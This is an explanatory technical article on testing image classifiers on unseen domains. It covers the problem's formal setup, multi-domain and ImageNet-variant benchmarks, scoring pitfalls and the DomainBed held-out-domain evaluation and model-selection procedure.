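# Testing Image Classifiers on Unseen Domains: Benchmarks, Protocols, and Changes to Training or Input

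## What domain generalization is and what a test on an unseen domain measures

Domain generalization is the problem of training a classifier on images from several sources so that it also works on images from a source not used in training. Each source is called a domain and has its own distribution of labelled images. For example, photographs are one domain, sketches are another, and the pictures from a single camera trap in a forest can be a third. Researchers train the classifier on labelled images from the training domains and don't use the test domain until the final measurement.

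*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) provides a standard example. Its dataset, PACS, contains 9,991 pictures of dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers took AlexNet, an early neural network already trained to classify photographs from the large ImageNet collection, and trained it further on the PACS photographs, paintings and cartoons together. It then labelled 54.07% of the sketches correctly. When they trained it on the other three styles instead, with photographs as the unseen domain, it labelled 87.70% of the photographs correctly.

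The 54% doesn't isolate the effect of the change in style, because sketches may be hard even for a classifier trained on them. Li and colleagues therefore also trained and tested within each domain, used that accuracy as a ceiling, and measured how far accuracy on an unseen domain fell below it. The gap averaged 20.2 points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS, an older benchmark whose four domains are all collections of photographs.

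The score also depends heavily on the network. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports 79.1% on the sketches in the same test, using a larger pretrained network, more varied training images and careful tuning. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 98.6% over the four choices of test domain, compared with 67.05% for AlexNet, after training only a linear classifier on frozen features from CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. All three results come from ordinary training on the pooled images, with no method designed for new domains. However, CLIP's own training data may well have included drawings of dogs, in which case "unseen" means only that the sketches were missing from the last stage of training.

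### The formal problem and ordinary training

Formally, a domain $d$ is a joint probability distribution $P^d(X,Y)$ over images $X$ and labels $Y$. The learner receives $m$ labelled datasets, one from each training domain, with $n_d$ examples in dataset $d$. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction, and the risk of a classifier $f$ in a domain is its expected loss there:

$$R^d(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^d}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

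If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Domain generalization aims for a classifier with low risk in a test domain that contributed no images to training, labelled or unlabelled. Testing a classifier on held-out sketches estimates only that classifier's risk in the sketch domain.

According to Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, Blanchard and colleagues first posed the problem in 2011 for classifying cells in patients' blood samples. A classifier trained on past patients did poorly on new ones, and nobody could collect new training data for each patient. Muandet and colleagues later named the problem domain generalization. Zhu and colleagues point out that the 2011 predictor could look at a new patient's whole unlabelled sample before classifying any cell in it. Most later research gives the classifier only a single image,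 and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still defines the field by its lack of any access to the target domain during training.

The baseline for everything that follows is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Nobody can compute the true risk, because nobody has the full distribution, so ERM minimizes the average loss on the examples at hand. For several domains Zhu and colleagues write the objective as

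$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{d=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}\ell\big(f(x_i^d),y_i^d\big).$$

This version gives every domain equal weight. A single average over all pooled images gives every image equal weight, so a domain with ten times as many images counts ten times as much. Both versions are called ERM, and they are equivalent when the domains are the same size. Neither version gives the classifier the domain an image came from. ERM is justified in ordinary supervised learning because training and test images come from the same distribution, so with enough data the average training loss approaches the expected test loss. This argument no longer holds when the test images come from a new domain.

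### What each setting allows the learner to see

Several neighbouring problems look alike from a distance and differ in which images the learner may use, and when.

| Setting | Available during training | Available later, before the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Labelled images from one distribution | The test image, from the same distribution |
| Domain generalization | Labelled images from the training domains | The test image |
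| Domain adaptation | Labelled images from the training domains, plus images from the test domain, usually unlabelled | The test image |
| Source-free adaptation | Labelled images from the training domains | The whole unlabelled test set, in a separate stage of further training |
| Test-time adaptation | Labelled images from the training domains | Unlabelled test images as they arrive, used to update the model |

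These distinctions matter when comparing published scores, because a method trained on a thousand unlabelled sketches has solved an easier problem than one trained on none, even if both report accuracy on the same test sketches. Zhu and colleagues add that domain adaptation aims at one fixed, known test domain, while domain generalization aims at a new domain drawn at random. For example, a hospital that wants a classifier for its own scanner has an adaptation problem, while a company that will sell to hospitals it has not yet identified has a generalization problem.

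Subpopulation shift is another related problem. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts found in real applications, use the term for cases where every test domain also appears in training, but in different proportions. In domain generalization, no test domain appears in training.

### Ways in which domains differ

A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways, $P(X)P(Y\mid X)$ and $P(Y)P(X\mid Y)$, and the usual names for shifts say which factor moves.

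Under covariate shift, the images change but the rule that maps an image to its label does not. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a classifier that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and must then classify cartoons. Under label shift, the classes change in frequency but each class looks the same as before. For example, deer might make up most of the pictures at one camera trap and a small fraction at the next, with the same deer, light and vegetation at both. Under concept shift, the rule itself changes. If one team of annotators labels a picture of a handled cup "mug" and another team labels the identical picture "cup", no classifier that sees only the picture can match both teams' labels.

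Real domains rarely differ in only one of these ways. A new camera trap, for example, changes both the background and the mix of species. Popular image benchmarks, however, mostly leave the true mapping from image to label unchanged. Of the seven datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled, they single out only Colored MNIST, an artificial set of tinted digits, as one where the domain alters this mapping.

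If one rule works for every domain, a classifier should gain little from knowing which domain an image comes from. Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding a short text description of the domain, such as "a pencil sketch", to each PACS image. Average accuracy rose from 95.0% to 95.4% with a small CLIP network and stayed at 98.6% with a large one. On a text dataset whose annotators disagreed about the sentiment of the same sentences, adding the annotator's profile raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. Ignoring the domain is therefore reasonable for recognizing dogs, but not for tasks where the labels depend on the annotator.

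Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, distinguish natural shifts, where the test set contains only unmodified images, from synthetic shifts, where someone has altered existing images to test robustness, for instance with noise, blur or simulated fog. They ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to the synthetic shifts in use at the time often led to little or no robustness to natural ones. A good score on artificially blurred photographs is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will do well on images from a new camera.

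PACS is natural by that definition, since people really drew the sketches. But Koh and colleagues group it with benchmarks that create a shift by splitting or combining disparate data, and they prefer shifts such as new hospitals and new cameras because those occur in use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz object that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply label some cartoons. Li and colleagues had argued the opposite in 2017, saying that one could just collect more photographs because they are so plentiful, whereas some styles of art have too few examples to train on, though this argument applies better to a rare school of painting than to cartoons of dogs.

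### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Nothing in the training data, by itself, says what the labels in a new domain will be. Take two classes, dog and horse, and imagine two possible test domains made of the same sketches. In domain A the labels are the ones a person would give. In domain B every label is reversed. Any classifier that answers correctly on a sketch in A answers wrongly on it in B, so

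$$\text{err}_A(f)+\text{err}_B(f)=1$$

for every $f$, and the average over the two is always one half. More photographs do not help, because both domains are compatible with all of them. A footnote in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) makes the same point with a flipped conditional probability.

Domain B is absurd, but only an assumption can rule it out. Covariate shift, the assumption that the rule $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in every domain, is too weak to exclude it. If the training domains contain no sketches, they don't constrain the rule for sketches, so any labeling of sketches is consistent with covariate shift. Excluding domain B requires a further assumption that connects drawn dogs to photographed ones.

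*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) describes one such connection. It treats an image as the product of causal factors (roughly, the animal's shape), which determine the label, and environmental factors, such as the medium or the background. It assumes that two different sets of causal factors cannot produce the same image unless they imply the same label probabilities. A scribble that could equally be a dog or a horse would violate this assumption. It also assumes that the training domains together cover every value of the causal factors, so the new domain may show familiar shapes in an unfamiliar medium but may not introduce shapes absent from the training domains. The paper cites work by Ahuja and colleagues showing that without this kind of overlap, generalization is impossible even in a simple linear problem.

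In practice, most benchmark builders rely on a looser argument, that people can classify the images in every domain. People recognize a dog in any style, and Taori and colleagues cite experiments in which humans did about equally well on the original ImageNet test set and on a later replication of it. This is decent evidence that a single good classifier exists, but not that photographs, paintings and cartoons contain enough information to learn it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question why anyone expects a network trained on realistic pictures to classify cartoons, and they call the assumptions behind every method in the field, including ERM, untestable. A failed test on sketches can therefore mean that the method was poor or that the training domains lacked the necessary information, and the score alone doesn't show which.

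### Good on average or good in the worst domain

"Low error on unseen domains" still leaves open how to combine the domains. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, set out the two usual aims. If test domains come from some distribution $Q$ over domains, the average-case aim is

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{d\sim Q}\,R^d(f),$$

and the worst-case aim, over the set $\mathcal{E}$ of all possible domains, is

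$$\min_f\ \max_{d\in\mathcal{E}} R^d(f).$$

Average accuracy across domains can hide severe failures in some of them. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) show that a classifier with an average error of 25% could be always right in three quarters of the domains and always wrong in the rest. Less extreme gaps occur in real data. On a satellite-image task in *WILDS*, a classifier's accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. The average may be the right target for someone estimating animal numbers over hundreds of cameras, but not for a patient at the one hospital where the classifier fails.

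Eastwood and colleagues note that minimizing worst-case risk with data from finitely many domains is impossible unless something limits how domains may differ, and that classifiers built for this goal tend to guard against events that rarely happen. As a compromise, they propose choosing the classifier with the smallest risk level $t$ such that $R^d(f)\le t$ holds with probability at least $\alpha$ over new domains. If each camera is a domain, setting $\alpha$ to 0.9 means the bound must hold for nine cameras in ten, and setting it to 1 restores the worst-case goal. Dwork and colleagues adopt a similar goal with a fixed error threshold, and assume only that some classifier in the chosen class keeps its error below a tolerable level in every domain.

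Both approaches treat the number of domains separately from the number of images. Dwork and colleagues bound the number of domains a learner needs in terms of the complexity of the class of classifiers, and show that far fewer can suffice when the domains resemble one another. The usual PACS test trains on three domains, which is very few for estimating a distribution over visual styles, however many images each contains. The AlexNet average of 67.05% and the low of 54.07% on sketches come from testing four classifiers, each trained with a different style left out, so neither figure is the average or the worst case of any single classifier.

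### Three places to intervene

To improve results on an unseen domain, one can change the training, the model's weights at test time, or the test image. Training-time methods alter the data, the loss, the optimizer or the weights before deployment. Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled test images to update the weights or statistics stored in the network. An input-level intervention keeps the classifier $f$ unchanged and gives it an altered image $\psi(x)$, perhaps cropped, stripped of its background or redrawn, so the prediction is $f(\psi(x))$. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, also classify such image changes as test-time adaptation. They write that weight updates can go wrong when test images are few or come from a mixture of domains, and that altering each image separately avoids this problem but takes more computation per image when a generative model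 redraws it. An input-level method also satisfies the access rules of domain generalization, provided that nobody used images from the test domain to design or tune $\psi$.

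## Choosing the test sets

The meaning of a score on an "unseen domain" depends on the test images. Most published tests follow one of two designs. In the first, researchers use a multi-domain dataset such as PACS, whose labelled domains share one set of classes, and hold out one domain for the test. In the second, they take a classifier trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and test it on new pictures of those classes.

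With a multi-domain dataset, experimenters can test whether a training method makes good use of varied training data, because they control the variety. However, every method needs its own training runs. An ImageNet variant is only a test set, so anyone can run an existing classifier on it within minutes. This allowed Taori and colleagues to compare 204 classifiers. But those classifiers differ in architecture, data and training, so a gap between two scores rarely has one identifiable cause.

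### Datasets with several labelled domains

The first five datasets in the table are the natural-image part of DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, and the table gives the sizes of the DomainBed versions. The other four are the image classification tasks in *WILDS*.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | 4 | Style |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | 4 | The photo collection |
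| Office-Home | 15,588 | 65 | 4 | Style and background |
| Terra Incognita | 24,788 | 10 | 4 | Camera-trap site |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | 6 | Style |
| iWildCam | 203,029 | 182 | 323 | Camera-trap site |
| Camelyon17 | 455,954 | 2 | 5 | Hospital |
| RxRx1 | 125,510 | 1,139 | 51 | Laboratory batch |
| FMoW | 523,846 | 62 | 80 | Year and world region |

Li and colleagues built PACS from the seven classes that three existing image collections and Google Images had in common. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists the size of each of its four styles as 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. Holding out the sketches leaves 6,062 images for training, compared with 8,321 when the photographs are held out. This smaller training set is part of the reason for the low scores on sketches.

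VLCS draws on four older photo collections, Caltech-101, LabelMe, SUN09 and PASCAL VOC 2007. *Discriminative Domain-Invariant Adversarial Network for Deep Domain Generalization* (2021) lists the shared classes as bird, car, chair, dog and person. When Li and colleagues plotted a network's features for PACS and VLCS, the PACS images separated by style, but the VLCS images were hard to tell apart by collection. Even so, ordinary training in DomainBed reaches 97.6% accuracy on Caltech-101 and 63.3% on LabelMe, probably because Caltech-101 pictures mostly show one centred object and LabelMe pictures are often whole scenes.

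*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the four domains of Office-Home as art, clip art, product pictures without a background, and ordinary photographs of things found in offices and homes. Going from product pictures to ordinary photographs changes the background more than the style.

DomainNet is far larger. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018) introduced it for domain adaptation. Its six domains are clip art, infographics, paintings, photographs, sketches and "quickdraw", which consists of hurried doodles from an online drawing game. Ordinary training in DomainBed gets 60.6% accuracy on the photographs and 12.8% on the doodles. The average across all six domains is 41.2%, or 46.8% without the doodles.

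In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tried to change the location and as little else as possible. They used camera traps, which stay in one spot and are triggered by heat or motion, so each camera's pictures share a background and no photographer frames the animal. The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 cameras, all in the American Southwest so that the species stay the same. The researchers trained on even-day images from ten cameras, then tested on odd-day images from the same cameras and on images from nine others. With 15 animal classes, the error rate was 19.1% at the familiar sites and 41.0% at the new ones. Cropping the images to the animal for both training and testing, which removed most of the background, lowered the rates to 8.1% and 19.6%, but error still more than doubled at new sites. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of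 cameras, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

The DomainBed version keeps ten classes and four of the cameras. A classifier trained in the ordinary way scores between 37.6% and 57.9%, depending on which camera is held out for testing, so a result on one camera is a poor guide to performance on another.

iWildCam has 323 cameras, which is much better in this respect. It grew out of a yearly competition, and *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) explains that the organizers have split the images by camera since 2018, so that no entrant can succeed by memorizing backgrounds. It also warns that wind and other false triggers can account for up to 70% of the pictures at a site. Sun, Leng and colleagues (2023), in *CIFAR-10-Warehouse*, point out another difficulty: most cameras record only some of the species, so researchers often merge the 323 domains into as few as two. That gives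 every class some images, but it hides how much cameras differ.

In the remaining *WILDS* image classification tasks, a classifier detects tumour tissue in slides from five hospitals (Camelyon17), identifies the genetic treatment cells received in images from different experimental batches (RxRx1), or identifies the use of a building or piece of land in satellite images (FMoW). Two other *WILDS* image tasks, estimating wealth from satellite images and locating wheat heads in field photographs, are not classification.

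### New test sets for ImageNet classifiers

| Test set | Images | Classes | Source of the images | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Flickr, by the original procedure | Nothing on purpose |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 313, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet | Paid workers photographing objects at home | Background, rotation, viewpoint |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Websites, keeping pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong | Selection for difficulty |
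| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Web searches for art, toys, tattoos and the like | Style and material |
| ImageNet-Sketch | about 50,000 | 1,000 | Web searches for "sketch of" each class | Style |

ImageNetV2 was meant to involve no shift. Recht and colleagues built it in 2019 by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, but classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images. To choose the images, they had asked workers which candidate pictures showed a given class. On an alternative version made of the pictures that workers selected most often, classifiers did about as well as on the original test set. The choice of which pictures count as clear examples can therefore change the score by ten points, even in a careful replication.

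For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues told the workers taking the photographs which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. They did this because web photographs of an object such as a chair nearly always show it upright in a likely place. Classifiers score 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, although some of that drop comes from the object's position in the frame and its small size.

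ImageNet-A needs more care, because its makers chose the images with a model. They ran a ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, on candidate photographs and kept the ones it misclassified. If $g$ is that network and $f$ is some other classifier, the score of $f$ on the kept images estimates

$$P\big(f\text{ is right}\mid g\text{ is wrong}\big).$$

This is zero for $g$ itself and low for any network that makes similar mistakes, so a ResNet-50 is a poor baseline on ImageNet-A. Two classifiers with equal accuracy on the unfiltered photographs can also get very different scores on ImageNet-A, and the one that makes fewer of the same mistakes as a ResNet-50 will score higher.

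ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch both change how objects are depicted. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, but leaves out its mirrored duplicates, black images and one class with the wrong contents. Agreement between scores on the two sets is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they shared no images.

The overlap between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also matters for a benchmark that tries to combine the two designs. Li, Min and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* that the usual multi-domain datasets have too few classes and images for models like CLIP. Their ImageNet-DG has many more classes than PACS. It uses ImageNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2 as training domains, and ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and the ImageNet evaluation images as test domains. However, the ImageNet evaluation images come from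 the same distribution as the ImageNet training images, so they measure in-distribution accuracy. Anyone using ImageNet-R as the unseen domain should first remove the drawings it shares with ImageNet-Sketch.

### Sets built to shift the background

Three datasets pair familiar classes with unusual backgrounds to test whether the background lowers a classifier's score. A low score on a new camera isn't enough to show that the background caused it.

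Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and water. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier does worst. Because all four combinations occur in training, Waterbirds tests classifiers under subpopulation shift, as *WILDS* defines it, not on an unseen domain.

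Spawrious has about 152,000 synthetic pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place, such as beach, jungle and snow. Lynch and colleagues made them with an image generator and used a captioning model to filter out failed pictures. In the simpler version, each breed has its usual background during training, and the breeds swap backgrounds for the test. A generator makes it easy to control every combination of breed and background, but its pictures may have quirks that photographs don't.

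CounterAnimal contains about 13,000 real photographs from the nature website iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues sorted the photographs of each of 45 animal classes into two groups, one with a common background and one with an uncommon background. A CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. The team kept the classes and backgrounds on which a CLIP model's accuracy dropped, so the set will tend to make CLIP look worse than networks with other weaknesses, which is a milder form of the problem with ImageNet-A. The set also can't isolate the effect of the background, because a bear on grass may differ from a bear on snow in pose, season or distance.

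### Choices that move the score without changing the model

ImageNet-R has 200 classes, but an ImageNet classifier produces a score $s_k(x)$ for each of 1,000. An evaluator can let it pick the highest of all 1,000 scores, or only the highest among the set $S$ of 200 classes that occur in the test. If the true class has the highest score of the 1,000, it also has the highest score in $S$, so

$$\text{accuracy over } S\ \ge\ \text{accuracy over all 1,000 classes}$$

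for every classifier, with a strict gain whenever restricting the options removes a wrong answer and the correct class is next in line.

The accuracy used for comparison has to be measured on the same classes as the shifted test set. ImageNet-R covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A standard ResNet-50 gets 36% on ImageNet-R and 92% on ImageNet photographs of those 200 classes when they are the only options, a drop of 56 points. Comparing 36% with its score of about 76% on the full ImageNet test would give a drop of only 40 points. The same mistake can even make a shift appear to help. Li, Min and colleagues report that CLIP without further training gets 66.7% on ImageNet and 74.0% on ImageNet-R, but this doesn't show that CLIP classifies tattoos and toys more accurately than photographs, because the ImageNet test has five times as many classes.

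Label mapping is harder when the two datasets define their classes differently. ObjectNet has one class for bicycles, while ImageNet has separate classes for mountain bikes and tandems. The usual mapping accepts either ImageNet label for any ObjectNet bicycle. Accepting only one would lower every classifier's score, some more than others.

Camera traps take pictures in bursts, so a test can score each picture or each burst. At new sites, Beery and colleagues measured 41.0% error when they scored each picture separately, 34.5% when they took the most confident prediction in each burst as the answer, and 28.7% when one correct picture was enough for the burst to count as correct. Studies also differ in which images they test on within the same domain. The 2021 adversarial-network paper tests on a random 30% of each VLCS domain, while DomainBed tests on 80%.

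If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, a perfect classifier scores only $1-\eta$. These errors matter most when scores are already high. On PACS, Li, Min and colleagues report 96.7% for their ordinary fine-tuning baseline and 97.6% with their method added. The difference is about 90 of 9,991 pictures, so a few dozen wrong labels could hide or falsely create a good part of it.

Keeping only the pictures that a model gets wrong makes label errors more common. Suppose 2% of 10,000 candidate pictures have wrong labels, and the filter model correctly classifies three quarters of the rest. It misclassifies 2,450 of the 9,800 correctly labelled pictures, and its prediction differs from the label on nearly all of the other 200. The filtered set then has about 2,650 pictures, of which 7.5% have wrong labels. Evaluators should check the labels by hand before they look at any scores. Deleting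 only the apparent label errors found among one model's failures would raise that model's score but leave in place the wrong labels that lower other models' scores.

### Are these realistic tests?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz objected that cartoons are easy to label, and suggested medical images from different hospitals and driving scenes from different cities as better tasks. They also asked how anyone could establish an upper bound on achievable accuracy. The within-domain accuracy used as a ceiling for PACS doesn't answer this, because training on cartoons exposes a network to things it may not be able to learn from photographs.

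By Li and colleagues' earlier argument, extra photographs are easy to collect too, so the objection applies to photo-only benchmarks such as VLCS. Another reply is to pick a task where labelling can't keep up with the pictures collected. Beery and colleagues note that a single study may use hundreds of camera traps and that experts sort the pictures by hand, which limits how much research gets done. A biologist could still label a few hundred pictures at each new site, so even here generalization without new labels is more a convenience than a necessity.

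A more modest defence of cartoons and sketches is that they help diagnose what a classifier relies on. A line drawing keeps the outline of a dog but removes its colour, fur and surroundings, so failure on drawings suggests that the classifier depended on those missing cues. This seems right, but it doesn't show that a PACS score predicts performance on images from different cameras or hospitals.

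Published results give a good reason not to rely on PACS alone, because the better of two classifiers on PACS can be the worse one on another test set. CLIP without further training gets 96.2% on PACS, while a ResNet-50 with DomainBed's ordinary training gets 85.7%. On Terra Incognita, which consists of camera-trap pictures, CLIP gets 33.8% and the ResNet-50 gets 47.2%. The comparison isn't clean, since the ResNet-50 had trained on camera-trap pictures and CLIP's web-scale data may have included plenty of drawings, but choosing a camera-trap classifier by its PACS score would still have meant picking the worse of the two.

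Realistic datasets can make failures hard to diagnose. In iWildCam the site, the species present, their frequencies and the vegetation all change together, so you can't tell from a low score which change caused it. Waterbirds may be more useful than a realistic test for understanding a failure, but it's much less useful for deciding whether to deploy a classifier.

### Many domains, and several shifts at once

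A benchmark with four domains also covers only a few sizes of shift, so its results may not hold at other sizes. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) tested classifiers on handwritten digits with noise added in ten steps. The classifiers that did best at a mild level often fell behind others at a stronger one, and in some cases one further step lowered accuracy by more than 10%. The paper's shifts are artificial (noise, rotation, low light), so the result doesn't show how classifiers behave under natural shifts, but it is a reason to test a wider range of them.

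Sun and colleagues built CIFAR-10-Warehouse, a collection of 180 test sets with 608,691 images in total. It uses the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a classic dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They made 143 of the sets by searching seven image sites for each class with a colour filter, and for 48 of these they added the word "cartoon" to the searches. They made the other 37 with an image generator, including 13 with unnatural combinations of object and setting. They then removed bad images by hand. Most sets hold between 300 and 8,000 images.

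They collected four more sets for training: photographs and cartoons from another search engine, and two generated sets. They trained a small network on one to four of these and averaged its accuracy over the 180 test sets. Ordinary training scored 72.3% with one training set and 87.9% with all four. The best specialized method, which penalizes large network outputs, scored 72.7% and 89.0%. Using four training sets instead of one therefore raised accuracy by more than 15 points, while changing the method raised it by at most about one. With one training set, the gain from the method was well within the variation between repeated runs.

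Sun and colleagues conclude that these methods help more on test sets close to the training data than on distant ones. Their results with one training set fit that conclusion, but with four, the same method gained 2.3 points on the cartoons from Baidu, the hardest group, and 0.6 on the photographs from Pexels, the easiest of the photograph groups. The four training sets included cartoons, so the cartoon test sets no longer tested an unseen style. The 180 test sets also amount to fewer than 180 independent tests, because red dogs from Google and red dogs from Bing aren't independent samples of the ways images can differ.

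Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, studied combinations of shifts using five datasets with several labelled attributes per image. In a collection of celebrity faces, for instance, the task is to tell men from women, and the other attributes are hair colour, hair style and smiling. By choosing which images to train on, they could tie an attribute to the label (a spurious correlation), make some of its values rare, or leave some values out, and they could apply different shifts to different attributes at once. In the test set, every combination of attribute values was equally common. This gave 33 cases per dataset, and three real tasks from *WILDS* (iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17) brought the total to 168 pairs of training and test data. They ran 26 methods on these pairs, training more than 100,000 models.

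Combined shifts were harder on average than single ones, but adding rare or missing values to a spurious correlation, the most damaging single shift, barely lowered accuracy further. A method that helped against one kind of shift tended to help against the others. This gives some support for using one test in place of another, at least within these controlled datasets, three of which show simple shapes or toys.

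The paper also concludes that simple data augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images, works best overall on both synthetic and real data. On real data, the benefit depends on pretraining. Pretrained networks with augmentation averaged 68.3% on the three *WILDS* tasks, compared with 61.6% for the plain pretrained ResNet-18. Without pretraining, networks with augmentation averaged 51.2%, compared with 53.9% for the plain network.

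Models that classified the images without training on the task did well on the controlled datasets and badly on the real ones. The larger CLIP model's score fell from 86.2% to 29.1%, and that of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, fell from 82.6% to 45.2%. Newer models would presumably score higher, but the size of the drop shows that scores on tidy images are a poor guide to performance on satellite pictures and tissue slides. Scores also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 49.0% to 86.4% for the open model LLaVA on one set of simple shapes.

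### From the claim to the test set

It helps to write down the intended claim before choosing a dataset. If the claim is about one hospital or forest, labelled images from that place are better evidence than any public benchmark. The table lists the more general claims that public benchmarks can support.

| Claim | Suitable test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A training method helps on new visual styles | DomainNet or Office-Home, with a score for each domain | PACS leaves strong pretrained models little room to improve |
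| A classifier works at new camera sites | iWildCam, scored by camera where possible | Many species are missing at any one site |
| A classifier works at new hospitals | Camelyon17, together with hospitals from other sources | Its standard split tests on a single hospital |
| A classifier doesn't depend on the background | Waterbirds or Spawrious for control, CounterAnimal for real photographs | CounterAnimal's selection works against CLIP |
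| An ImageNet classifier copes with fresh photographs | ImageNetV2, and ObjectNet for odd angles and places | ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet |
| An ImageNet classifier recognizes drawings and other depictions | ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch | The two share images |
| One classifier handles hard photographs better than another | ImageNet-A, if neither resembles the ResNet-50 that filtered it | The score depends on whose mistakes defined "hard" |
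| A method helps in most domains, not just on average | CIFAR-10-Warehouse or iWildCam | Domains from similar sources aren't independent |
| A method helps when several things change together | The controlled combinations of Jeon and colleagues, then a *WILDS* task | The controlled images are much simpler than real ones |

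## Running the evaluation with one domain held out

Even with a fixed test set, a classifier's score depends on how the experimenters tune it and which of their trained networks they report. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz set a standard procedure for both choices in their DomainBed software, and many later papers follow it, at least in part. The 2020 version of their study compares ERM with eight other methods. For the 2021 conference version, they reran everything with thirteen other methods, and the scores changed slightly. DomainBed figures below come from the 2020 version unless marked 2021.

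### The procedure

Take PACS, with the sketches as the first test domain.

1. Set the sketches aside. Photographs, paintings and cartoons are the training domains.
2. Split every domain at random into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%). The large parts of the training domains are for training, and their small parts are for comparing models. The sketches have a large part too, for the final score, and a small part that only oracle selection uses.
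3. Draw 20 random hyperparameter settings and train a network with each. For ERM these are the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and dropout. Most rival methods have extra ones.
4. Choose one of the 20 networks by a selection rule.
5. Measure its accuracy on the large part of the sketches.
6. Do the same with each of the other styles as the test domain, drawing new settings each time, and average the four accuracies.
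7. Repeat everything from step 2 until there are three complete runs, with new splits, new settings and new initial weights. Report the mean and its standard error.

Testing one method on PACS this way requires training 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 networks, not counting any for cross-validation. The whole 2020 study required 45,900.

Step 7 takes the most compute. Searching once and rerunning only the winning setting with new random seeds would take less, but it would measure only the variation from training and miss the variation from the search. If the search happened to find a good learning rate for one method but not for another, every rerun would repeat that advantage.

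### Choosing among the twenty networks

In ordinary supervised learning, you choose the model that does best on spare images from the test distribution. When one domain is held out, you aren't supposed to have such images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules for choosing a model in this setting.

**Training-domain validation** pools the small parts of the photographs, paintings and cartoons and picks the network with the highest accuracy on them. This is reasonable if the test domain resembles the training domains, but otherwise the best network on photographs may not be the best on sketches.

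**Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** trains three networks for every setting. One trains on photographs and paintings and is scored on cartoons, and the other two are scored on paintings and on photographs after training on the remaining two styles. The experimenter picks the setting with the best average score and retrains with it on all three styles. The justification is that the training and test domains all come from one distribution over domains, so accuracy on unfamiliar cartoons is evidence about accuracy on unfamiliar sketches. The method requires training three times as many networks, and each learns from two domains, while the final classifier learns from three.

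**Oracle selection** picks the network with the highest accuracy on the small part of the sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid benchmark but report it for comparison. They check that accuracy only once per hyperparameter setting, at the end of training. Because of that limit, an oracle score isn't strictly an upper bound. On Office-Home, ERM got 67.1% with the oracle and 67.5% with training-domain validation.

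Leave-one-domain-out *evaluation* is easily confused with leave-one-domain-out *cross-validation*. Evaluation is the outer loop, which produces the reported score by testing on the sketches. Cross-validation is an optional inner loop that chooses a setting without using the sketches. *DGSAM* (2025), for instance, describes its evaluation as "leave-one-out cross-validation" although it selects models on validation images from the training domains. The mix-up is harmless there because the paper spells out the rule. It is harmful when someone picks the hyperparameters with the best average over the four outer scores, because that is oracle selection on every domain at once.

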